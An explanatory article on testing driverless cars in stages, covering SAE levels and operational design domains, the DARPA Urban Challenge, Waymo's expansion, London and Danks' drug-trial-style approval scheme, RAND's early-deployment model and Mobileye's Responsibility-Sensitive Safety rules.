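# Driverless cars as a case for testing autonomous systems in simple scenarios before complex ones

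## What staged validation of a driverless car involves

A driverless car is a road vehicle that software can drive with nobody on board ready to take over. Developers normally test the software first in simulation, then on a private track, then on public roads with a trained person at the wheel, and finally with the driver's seat empty, in an area that grows over time. Staged validation means testing in order of rising difficulty or exposure, and starting each stage only after the previous one has yielded evidence. Writers on AI policy and safety have used the sequence for cars as a model for other autonomous systems, much as others point to the phases of a drug trial. It is still unclear how well good results in simple conditions predict safety in harder ones.

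### How the car drives itself

The system that drives a driverless car is called an automated driving system (ADS). *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the engineering association SAE International, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can do the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS because it acts only briefly and leaves the rest of the driving to the person.

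Most designs split the work among modules, which *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes as a chain. The chain starts with sensors such as cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A perception module turns their readings into objects and road events, such as a cyclist or a closed lane. A planning module predicts what happens next and picks a path, and a control module follows that path using the steering, brakes and motor. An end-to-end design instead uses one system to go directly from sensor input to control of the car. Tesla builds its software this way, using a neural network trained on video of human driving, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. With modules, an engineer can test whether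 perception found the cyclist separately from whether planning slowed down for her, while an end-to-end system has fewer intermediate steps to check.

Planning is the least intuitive part. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes three layers of planning in Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe that won a 2007 race for driverless vehicles. The top layer compared whole routes and could choose a slower road over a faster one that required a U-turn. The middle layer decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at an intersection. The bottom layer generated possible paths to points a fixed distance ahead, some left of the lane's centre and some right, with a smooth and a sharp version of each. It scored every path for closeness to obstacles, distance from the centreline and smoothness, and the car followed the one with the best score.

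SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, two of which matter here. Level 2 is driver assistance: the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to watch the road and deal with whatever the system misses. At Level 4, the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within stated conditions and, if something breaks, brings the car to a safe stop without help. A person inside is a passenger and may sleep. The driverless taxis now in service are Level 4 vehicles.

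A Level 4 car under test looks much like a Level 2 car, because a test driver watches the road and is ready to take the wheel. SAE International's standard still classifies it as Level 4 because the levels record what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do. SAE also states that no practical set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level. A car's level therefore describes how driving tasks are meant to be divided between the car and the person, not how well the car performs its share.

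People can still help a driverless car while it operates. In remote assistance, staff elsewhere answer the system's queries or give it guidance. For example, if a car stops at unannounced roadworks, a remote worker might send it a new path around them. The ADS still steers and brakes. If the remote worker steered and braked in real time, the standard would classify this as remote driving, which it does not count as automation.

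### The conditions a safety claim covers

Every Level 4 system has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which its developers intend it to drive. For example, a driverless taxi's ODD might be mapped streets in one city, at speeds up to 35 mph, when it isn't snowing. All the conditions have to hold at once, so a snowstorm puts the taxi outside its ODD even on a mapped street.

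ODDs vary widely. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Airport shuttles on fixed, fenced tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. "Level 4" alone therefore gives little idea of how hard the driving is, and a claim that a car is safe means little without its ODD. According to the standard, companies may limit an ODD for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, as well as technical ones. A larger service area can therefore reflect better software, a bigger budget, or both.

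Engineers distinguish verification from validation when they assess a system in its operational design domain (ODD). Verification means checking that the system meets its written specification, such as a requirement to stop fully at every red light. Validation means checking that a system built to that specification is fit for the traffic it will meet. A car could pass verification and still be unfit for that traffic if, for example, its specification doesn't cover a police officer waving it through a red light.

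A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The evidence includes test results, and the safety case must include the reasons those results are relevant to the operational design domain (ODD) in question. A safety case for a 35-mph taxi would not support running the same car on a motorway.

### The usual stages

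Companies and regulators differ in the details, and some authorities tie permits to particular steps, but the common order is this:

1. **Simulation** lets developers repeat rare and dangerous situations as often as they like, with no one near a vehicle.
2. **Closed-course testing** adds the real car, with its real brakes, tyres and sensors, on a private track where the testers control the other road users.
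3. **Public-road testing with a test driver** adds traffic that nobody scripted, while a person in the car can still take over.
4. **A driverless trial** removes that person, so the system has to cope with its own mistakes and failures, with remote assistance at most.
5. **Service in a wider ODD** adds passengers and miles, and then new districts, hours, weather or types of road.

Testers have the most control over what happens around the car in simulation, less on a closed course, and the least on a public road, according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025). On a public road, they can choose little besides the route. Control makes precise tests possible. A scenario is a described traffic situation that unfolds over time, and it becomes concrete once every speed, distance and position has a value. In the form Li and colleagues use, the tester sets the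 car's starting state and scripts the movements of everything around it. Only the car's own behaviour is left open, and a checking program marks the result as a pass or a fail.

In practice, testing moves back and forth between the early stages. The Boss team tried new algorithms in simulation or on replayed sensor data, then moved them to the vehicle once they seemed mature. Driving the real car often exposed faults that the offline work had missed, and the team went back to fix the algorithm. The team also kept a playbook of more than 250 driving events, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed intersection, and reran a standard set of them to check that software changes had not broken anything that used to work. Long endurance drives exposed a different sort of fault. On one of them, Boss's base vehicle lost all electrical power, and the team traced the failure to a 2-millimetre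 gash in a signal line, which a simulator built to model traffic would not be expected to include.

Simulation has grown a great deal since then. According to The Straits Times, Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go taxi service, claims that its Apollo World simulator can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day. Baidu equates this to about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver. That figure measures only the quantity of simulated driving, and the value of each kilometre depends on how closely the simulated road users behave like real ones.

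The recent expansion of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, illustrates the later stages. For its planned German service, Waymo said it would first map streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In San Diego, which was further along, Waymo gradually opened driverless rides to people who had signed up, as Compton reported in September in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). The service area was then about 50 square miles, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. On 14 October, Waymo let anyone in the city hail a car, as it announced in *From the road* (2026), and within three weeks it had extended the area north to La Jolla. Waymo increased the number of users and the size of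 the service area at separate times, which makes it easier to trace a new problem to its cause.

A company can also move back a stage, as Waymo did when it returned to stage 3 on freeways. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after two incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега.

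### Two meanings of "simple"

The advice to test in simple conditions before complex ones combines two ideas, and a test can satisfy one without the other. One is that the car should face easier driving situations first, with empty roads before crowded ones and dry weather before rain. The other is that early tests should expose the public to less risk, whatever the car is doing.

| Test | Driving situation | Exposure of the public |
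|---|---|---|
| Car alone on a private track at low speed | Easy | None |
| Simulated child running out from between parked cars | Hard | None |
| Test driver supervising the car in dense city traffic | Hard | Some |
| Driverless taxi on quiet streets on a dry morning | Mostly easy | High |
| Driverless taxi passing freeway roadworks at night | Hard | High |

The usual stages track exposure much more closely than difficulty. Li and colleagues point out that testers run critical scenarios, the ones most likely to reveal a defect, in simulation or on closed courses, whereas ordinary road driving is uneventful for long periods. A car may therefore meet its hardest situations in stage 1 and spend most of stage 3 in routine traffic. Difficulty rises again in stage 5, when the operator adds freeways or snow and exposure is already high.

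The two ideas also rest on different reasons. Keeping exposure low limits who gets hurt if the car fails, which is worthwhile even if testers learn nothing about later stages. Starting with easy situations assumes that basic faults will show up where they are easy to trace, and that competence at simple tasks will carry over, at least in part, to harder ones. These assumptions can be wrong. A test can also be too easy to be informative. Li and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive straight through. The car passes, but the tester cannot tell whether it was driving well or would have run a red light too.

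### From a military race to a taxi service

The contest that Boss won already tested vehicles in stages. The US military's research agency, DARPA, had held desert races for driverless vehicles in 2004, when none finished, and in 2005, when five did. The 2007 contest, the Urban Challenge, took place on the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California, and required vehicles to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Eighty-nine teams applied and submitted technical papers, which DARPA used to choose 53 teams to demonstrate simple manoeuvres, such as passing a stopped car. It then invited 35 of them (36 according to Urmson and colleagues) to an eight-day qualifying event.

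The qualifying event had three courses. Course B was a long drive through a neighbourhood with parked cars and obstacles but no moving traffic. Course C tested four-way intersections and blocked roads. Course A required vehicles to merge into and turn across dense traffic, and was the hardest course for many of them. The public was behind barriers on all three, so the courses differed far more in difficulty than in how much they exposed the public to risk.

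Eleven teams reached the final, an 85-kilometre drive on a route their vehicles shared with one another and with dozens of cars driven by professionals. Each team received its list of checkpoints five minutes before the start. Almost half the vehicles were out by mid-morning, including one that went astray in a parking lot and that officials stopped just short of a building. Six finished, three of them without human intervention. The qualifying rounds had some predictive value, since Boss ranked first in them and then won. But all eleven vehicles had passed every earlier test, and five still failed the final, which was longer and combined skills that the earlier courses had tested separately. Even Boss hesitated where a dirt road met a paved one, because a slight lidar miscalibration made the sloping ground register as an obstacle. Eleven vehicles are too few to support a general rule, but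 the same pattern is worth looking for in later evidence.

Google's driverless-car project began in 2009 and became Waymo in 2016. Waymo has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its Los Angeles service area covered about 210 square miles before the latest extension and still excludes the city's main airport. Across all its cities, Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to figures cited in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

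Mynet's Turkish overview *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026) reports that at the end of 2026 Waymo operates in 15 US metropolitan areas. It adds that driverless taxis also carry paying passengers in parts of several Chinese cities, including Wuhan and Beijing, and in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *百度李彦宏：无人驾驶出租车安全记录大约是人类司机的 10 倍* (2026), Baidu says Apollo Go is present in 28 cities worldwide but does not say how many have driverless service. The same report says Apollo Go is still running road tests in London and Switzerland.

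## Why a single fixed test cannot license a machine driver

In many countries, a learner who passes one road test may drive anywhere, at any hour and in any weather. No comparable test exists for an automated driving system (ADS). David Danks and Alex John London, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Regulating Autonomous Systems* (2017) that it may be impossible to write one. They wanted regulators to approve driverless cars in phases instead, as they do new drugs. *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) described what the phases would contain.

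### The judgement a human driver supplies

Today a vehicle has to meet performance standards, and its driver has to pass a separate test of knowledge and skill. A car that drives itself would need both approvals, but London and Danks think neither suits it.

A performance standard fixes some conditions and sets a limit. For example, it might require a car to stop within a given distance from a given speed on a dry, level surface. The result is useful only if the part being tested later works in similar conditions, and usually something outside the part ensures that it does. For an engine module, the rest of the machinery determines the conditions. With ordinary cruise control, the driver judges whether the road and traffic suit a fixed speed. Some cruise control adjusts its own speed, but the driver still decides when to turn it on and keeps watching in case conditions change.

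An ADS takes over that judgement. It has to recognise its situation and choose suitable behaviour, such as steering round a parked delivery van but waiting behind a school bus that is letting children off. A pass/fail standard for this ability can't begin by fixing the situation, because recognising the situation is what it has to test. The US Department of Transportation took the opposite view in 2016, when it suggested that researchers develop new metrics, thresholds and test procedures for automated cars and add them to the federal vehicle standards. Four years later, those standards still did not address automated driving systems, according to Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology.

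A driving examiner watches a learner on a short, simple route and infers that she can cope with roads she has never seen. This works tolerably well for a human learner because she spent years recognising people, vehicles and bad weather before she started to drive. An automated driving system may recognise the same things by different cues, and those cues may stop working in another city.

London and Danks list seven questions that anyone writing a standard would have to answer. Can developers list every situation the car will meet? Does each situation have features that identify it, and do those features still identify it in another city or after pedestrians change their habits? Can the sensors detect those features in all conditions, and how quickly does the car recover if it misreads them? Boss, the 2007 race winner, made this kind of error when it mistook sloping ground for an obstacle.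 Another question is how reliably the car behaves acceptably once it has read the situation correctly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's mathematical model of safe distances and responses, partly addresses this question.

The argument is weaker for a car with a narrow operational design domain (ODD). London and Danks limit their conclusion to vehicles that operate outside clear, well-defined contexts. An airport shuttle on a fenced track operates almost entirely within such a context, and a regulator could plausibly write a fixed test for it. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) suggests a way to set a fixed threshold for any ODD. A tester would divide the number of different tests with a verified safe result, N_sv, by the minimum number of tests that the ODD requires, N_min. The regulator would then choose a passing value for the ratio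 r = N_sv / N_min.

However, calculating N_min requires knowing which tests the ODD calls for, and a dangerous scenario that nobody has thought of is counted in neither number. The passing value can't be 100% either, because some scenarios may have no safe outcome, such as when a pedestrian steps out too close for any brakes to stop the car in time. Even with a narrow ODD, the car still has to judge some of its context. For example, a taxi allowed to drive only in dry weather has to detect when it starts to snow.

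Fixed tests remain useful for rejecting cars. If a car runs a red light on a closed course, it isn't ready, whatever else it can do. The regulator learns much less from a pass, because it covers only the situations in the test.

### Approving the truck together with its routes

If a test result holds only under certain assumptions about where the car will run, a regulator needs to approve those assumptions along with the car. London and Danks call the combination an "ensemble". It consists of the hardware, the software, and a set of models and constraints that specify the environments in which the car will operate, how much variation it should handle, and what it should do in each kind of situation.

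London and Danks give the example of a delivery truck. Suppose a developer builds it to carry packages from an airport to a few depots along controlled roads. The developer can list the routes and say a good deal about the traffic and obstacles on them. If the developer then wants the same truck, with the same sensors and code, to deliver to any address in the city, it has to deal with a much wider range of situations, perhaps including blocked driveways and children playing in the street. The assumptions behind the first approval no longer hold, so they would treat the truck as a new ensemble that needs a new evaluation.

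A closed road may force even the depot truck onto a detour that its developer did not plan for. The developer must therefore either make the truck capable of taking any route to the depots or restrict when it can run.

An ensemble includes the vehicle, its ODD, and what the developer expects to happen on the streets in that ODD, for example that most pedestrians cross at corners. If a new tram stop changes where people cross, that expectation becomes false even though the ODD has not changed. A regulator who had seen only the ODD would have no reason to conduct another review.

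London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any feature of the ensemble changes, but give no rule for telling minor changes from major ones. Taken literally, their requirement would cover both Waymo's extension to La Jolla and a one-line fix to its code. A regulator would need such a rule in practice, and it would be hard to write because a small software change can affect the car's behaviour in situations that nobody retested.

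### Three phases and their drug-trial counterparts

A new drug goes through laboratory and animal studies, then trials in small groups of people, then larger trials that usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Regulators use that evidence to decide whether to approve it, and they keep watching for side effects once doctors prescribe it. London and Danks see the same kind of ignorance with drugs and driverless cars. Either may work well in tests without anyone knowing exactly why, or which features of its surroundings it depends on, and those surroundings keep changing.

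Early-phase testing is exploratory and takes place in simulation and in controlled physical settings such as a test track. Developers systematically vary the conditions until the car starts to fail, to learn the limits within which it works. They record those limits in a model that predicts which further changes would cause failures. London and Danks insist on experiments because they doubt that developers can identify all the relevant situations by analysis alone. Before the car goes on public roads, the regulator should receive detailed information about every part of the ensemble, including the assumptions.

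According to Rea's Carnegie Mellon announcement, *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*, the 2017 article called its simulated tests "pre-clinical trials". The comparison is weak because a simulator includes only what its programmers put in, so it usually can't surprise the researcher as an animal can. A mouse's liver, for example, works whether or not the researcher understands livers. Track tests with a real car partly make up for what the simulator leaves out.

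**Transitional testing** moves the car to public roads under close monitoring. The 2017 version of the scheme put trained human "co-pilots" in the car for this phase. London and Danks say that the tests should begin in "ideal" conditions and then add complexity, noise and novelty, as a precaution, because at the start nobody has real-world experience of the car. They offer no evidence that success in ideal conditions predicts success in hard ones, but their scheme doesn't assume it, since the car is tested separately in each new set of conditions. As in the usual stages, the tests become easy again when the car first drives among the public, so difficulty doesn't rise steadily across the phases.

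London and Danks call a claim such as two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative", because it leaves out where and in what conditions the car drove. One car might have driven those miles on wide suburban roads in sunshine, and another in a crowded city through a winter. The same claim would be true of both cars, but a regulator would learn nothing about driving in snow from the first car's record. London and Danks concede that a car probably meets a variety of situations over so many miles, so the figure has some value. But a regulator needs evidence about particular situations, and testers have to arrange for the car to meet them. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* likewise warns that a large mileage can be deceptive because it doesn't guarantee that the car has met enough different scenarios. Even if testers record the conditions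 perfectly, they need an enormous number of miles to measure the rate of a rare event such as a fatal crash.

This phase corresponds to the human trials a drug goes through before approval, and the analogy is weakest here. The largest of those trials typically assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug. Transitional testing has no comparison group, so it can show whether a car handles a junction in the rain but not whether people there are safer than they would have been with human drivers. Developers also keep changing the car's software during testing, partly in response to the results, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trials.

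**Confirmatory testing** begins when the developer believes, and the regulator agrees, that the car can operate independently in its intended area. It checks whether the car recognises and responds to the situations there, and it measures the car's reliability over an adequate period. At first, trained engineers supervise the car and log each time they intervene. If they trace a problem and change the ensemble, the change usually needs more testing.

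London and Danks compare this phase to the period when doctors prescribe a new drug and manufacturers report side effects. Doctors are trained to decide which patients should take a drug, but a passenger who hails a driverless taxi has no such training and no say in how it drives. However, a taxi is easier to restrict to approved uses, because its operator can program it to refuse any trip outside its approved area, while a doctor may prescribe a drug for a condition that no trial covered.

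The scheme needs a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration that can keep cars off the market, monitor them after approval and order changes. It could compel companies to disclose test data but would keep trade secrets confidential. It would set benchmarks for each context, such as a number of hours without human intervention or a tolerable accident rate, and approve a car only in the contexts where it met them. California's permits already divide approval into steps, but the regulator London and Danks propose would have much wider powers over design data.

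### Consent, delay and capture

People in a drug trial can learn the risks before agreeing to take part, but a cyclist who shares a street with a car under test hasn't agreed to the experiment. London and Danks call this a legitimate concern and admit that their last phase is partly an experiment on the public, because it tests how the car copes with conditions for which nobody has data. They reply that some learning has to happen on real roads, because laboratories can't reproduce everything, and that a regulator able to adjust or halt the experiment protects the public better than the existing system.

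That reply gives a good reason to prefer supervised experiments to unsupervised ones, but the cyclist still hasn't consented. The closest everyday precedent is the learner driver, whom other road users never agreed to meet either. Society accepts learners because they drive under supervision and because everyone had to learn once. But every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one fault can recur on hundreds of streets before anyone notices. Being able to stop the whole fleet quickly is therefore important to London and Danks's reply.

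London and Danks accept that the phases would also slow development. They think the benefits probably outweigh the delay, and they point out that society already accepts this tradeoff for drugs. Customers can punish the maker of an unreliable phone by switching brands, but they can't judge a drug or a driverless car for themselves, and a bad one may kill them. London and Danks add that strict approval would help careful companies. Without it, a cheap, poorly made car could win customers, crash, and turn the public against the whole industry.

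The proposal for a new regulator contains little about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It mentions capture as a natural worry but sets it aside with other questions of political feasibility. Some features of the scheme might even increase the danger. The regulator would depend on companies for its data and pass lessons between them as a "trusted partner", so its staff would work closely with the people they regulate. The proposal also predicts that developers will resist the regulator's creation, because a few companies would bear the costs while the benefits would be spread thinly across the public.

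### The case for early deployment

London and Danks do not estimate how many people might die while regulators wait for evidence, but *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the US research organisation RAND, does. It compares a policy that lets consumers buy automated cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long run under any of the conditions tested. At best, the number of deaths was about the same, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

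The estimates come from a model whose user chooses the assumptions. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists them: how much people would drive without automated cars, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, how fast and how far automated cars spread, how they affect the amount of driving, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. From these assumptions, the model calculates the deaths that would follow each year, with and without automated cars.

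In a simplified model where total driving stays the same, automated cars save about D × s × i lives a year, where D is the number of deaths human drivers would cause, s is the automated cars' share of all driving, and i is the fraction by which they are safer than human drivers. With 37,000 deaths a year, roughly the US figure for 2016, cars that are 10% safer and do 5% of the driving save 185 lives. Cars that are 90% safer and do 80% of the driving save about 26,600. Most of the benefit comes decades after launch, when the cars are common and much safer than human drivers.

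RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Automated cars do 80% of driving | 2060 | 2070 |
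| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves argue that driverless cars improve faster once many of them are on the road, because the software learns from experience. That effect is small in this pair of futures, where the late cars become nearly perfect only five years after the early ones. Most of the difference of 520,000 lives comes from the 20-year head start in sales, since drivers take decades to replace their cars.

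The finding that waiting never saves lives in the long run also follows fairly directly from the assumptions. If cars are safer than human drivers on the day they go on sale, and selling them doesn't slow their improvement, then an earlier launch will normally save lives. The model adds an estimate of how many. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that, in the short term, early launch saved more lives than waiting in "nearly all" conditions. Extra driving could produce an exception. If cars are 10% safer per mile but people travel 15% more, deaths rise by 3.5%, because 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035.

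Waiting would do little harm if developers could quickly make cars nearly perfect without putting many on the road, but Kalra and Groves considered this implausible. Simulators such as Baidu's are meant to let cars do some of their learning off the road. RAND's online tool *Enemy of Good* (2017), which lets readers change the model's assumptions, describes the forces in the model as "deeply uncertain."

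Kalra's own conclusion was more moderate than the headline numbers. She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. London and Danks had a similar worry, that bad cars would discredit good ones. Kalra said the best policy probably lay between launching cars that are barely better than average and waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the research.

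The total number of lives saved doesn't settle who should bear the risk. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that society might reject a change that reduces deaths overall but kills more cyclists. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Schneier relays an objection based on the same drug comparison that London and Danks use: a company testing a cancer drug can't ignore trial rules on the grounds that patients would die of cancer anyway. This is a strong objection to skipping tests, but a weaker one to RAND's policy, which requires cars to be safer than human drivers before they go on sale.

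RAND imagined consumers buying cars that could soon drive almost anywhere. The first widely available driverless cars were instead taxis, such as Waymo's, that operated in limited areas. A taxi company can launch early in easy conditions and add harder ones later, which gives it some of the benefits of both proposals. Groves had similarly argued in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017) that cars may take a very long time to do much better than people in all conditions, but could bring large benefits in some conditions much sooner.

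RAND's policy still needs a way to tell that a car is 10% safer before it goes on sale. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) cautions against using a national death rate as the benchmark, because the benchmark should match the car's ODD. A taxi that avoids snow and fast roads ought to beat the national average even if it drives no better than people on the same roads in the same conditions. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted method for checking whether a car had reached the threshold, and Kalra and Paddock had already concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone could not prove it. The case for early deployment therefore depends on a measurement much like the one London and Danks doubt any single test can make.

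## Formal rules for driving decisions and what their proofs cover

If road tests can't show in advance that a driverless car is safe enough, its developer can instead try to prove something about the car's decisions. The rules for those decisions must be precise enough for mathematics, so "keep a sensible distance" has to become a formula that gives the distance in metres. The best-known set of these rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the Israeli company Mobileye. Its designers proved that a car obeying RSS never causes a crash, as long as certain assumptions about sensors, brakes, roads and other drivers hold.

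### Unequal harms and uncertain outcomes

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, ask how a driverless car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost, and whether national standards should settle such tradeoffs. Suppose a car can either scrape a parked van, with certain damage of $20,000, or brake in its lane, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring a cyclist. The expected costs are equal if a serious injury counts as $20 million, because 0.001 × $20 million = $20,000. Software that minimizes expected cost will scrape the van if the figure is higher and brake if it is lower. Even if a programmer never considers the figure, her software will behave as if she had chosen one.

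Human drivers face the same tradeoffs but settle them individually, by instinct. An automated driving system (ADS) follows a program that makes these decisions many times a minute and in much the same way across a whole fleet. The harms are also easy to picture, from a scratched door to a death. This helps explain why writers on AI so often use cars to show that machines need explicit decision rules.

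Public debate has centred on a rarer kind of choice, the trolley problem. In the original thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a crash is unavoidable and the software must choose the victim. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that this is a bad model of driving. The bystander makes one decision with known outcomes, while a car makes a long series of decisions based only on probabilities. Each action also changes what the car can detect next. For example, a car that slows beside a parked van loses a second or two but gets a better view of whatever is behind it. Roff adds that a system that learns from rewards would need hundreds or thousands of practice dilemmas with the right answer marked, and philosophers haven't agreed on the right answer.

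Davnall (2019) objects on different grounds, arguing in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little the car would know about the outcome. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* reports the philosopher Himmelreich's objection that trolley cases treat design as a purely moral problem, when people who disagree about morality also need a political settlement. Surveys may not supply that settlement, since people's answers changed when Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, added time pressure and an option beyond the usual two.

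*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the thought experiments against four arguments that they are irrelevant. Keeling also notes that some writers on automated cars are concerned with a different kind of dilemma, which comes up in normal driving, such as how heavily to brake. These everyday dilemmas, including the choice between the van and the cyclist, recur constantly and already involve probabilities, so Roff's objections have little force against them.

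De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, want to replace the dilemmas with tests of ordinary driving sense. Like London and Danks, they doubt that an automated car deserves the trust a human learner gets after one driving test. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*, the car's behavior should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. Testers still need a definition of "reasonable", and RSS is an attempt to provide one.

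### The duty of care in metres

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). All three worked for Mobileye, which develops automated driving technology and so has a commercial interest in which standard regulators choose. They wanted a proof of safety partly because they calculated that showing it through mileage alone would take an impractical amount of driving.

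Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is based on the duty of care, a principle of tort law under which people must take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. A careful driver prepares for the worst that other drivers might reasonably do, but not for everything that is physically possible, and RSS defines "reasonably" in numbers. It isn't meant to guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because no car can guarantee that. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can do nothing if one of them steers into it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying off the road.

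The designers required the rules to match how people understand the law, allow normal driving, and be simple enough for an engineer to prove that a car obeys them. The need to allow normal driving excludes some rules that sound safe. For example, a car that could change lanes only when no other driver had to adjust at all would hold up traffic.

RSS formalises five rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
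2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

For the first rule, the designers imagine two cars in one lane and work out the worst reasonable case. The lead car suddenly brakes as hard as RSS allows. The following car is accelerating at that moment and keeps accelerating until its software responds. It then brakes, but only as hard as it can guarantee. The minimum safe gap is:

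d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the following car's speed and u is the lead car's. The response time is ρ, the following car's greatest acceleration is a, and its guaranteed braking is b. B is the lead car's assumed hardest braking. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the lead car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the lead car moves forward while it stops. If the result is negative, d is zero.

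Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, and the following car has a response time of 0.5 seconds. The following car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and will then brake at 4 m/s² or more, while the lead car may brake at up to 8 m/s². If the following car accelerates fully during the response time, it covers 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs up to another 57.8 m to stop, and the lead car can stop in 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m, slightly more than the 40 m given by the two-second rule.

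The result depends heavily on the numbers that go into it:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 63 m |
| Lead car could stop instantly | 68 m |
| Braking halves for both cars | 76 m |
| Braking halves for the following car only | 101 m |

When the gap falls below d, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". During the response time, the following car may accelerate at up to a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The lead car is only required not to brake harder than B.

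A similar formula gives a safe gap to the side, and a situation is dangerous only when both gaps are too small. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise but not sideways, so neither has to react. If one drifts towards the other until the sideways gap is also too small, it has to stop drifting. Two cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so the car behind has to brake when the lengthwise gap also becomes too small.

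The fifth rule applies when another driver doesn't respond properly. If a car can avoid an impending crash by braking or steering, it must do so, as long as it doesn't breach its duties to everyone else. RSS therefore permits a swerve that Davnall would reject, provided the car can establish that the space beside it is free.

### Why an obedient car causes no crash

The proof works by induction. It shows that a car that is safe at one moment and obeys the rules will reach another safe moment without a collision, and so on for as long as it drives.

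A car that obeys RSS starts moving only when the gap ahead is safe. Before it could hit the car in front, the gap would have to shrink to d, the distance at which it becomes dangerous. That distance is long enough for the proper response to work even if the lead car brakes at rate B, so the following car either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. If it stops, it doesn't move again until the gap is safe, and the same argument then applies.

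In traffic with many cars, the software works out the proper response to each other car separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration, which also satisfies the weaker limits. This works only because no rule ever requires a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered also requiring a car to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind. A car caught between a braking driver ahead and a speeding one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at once.

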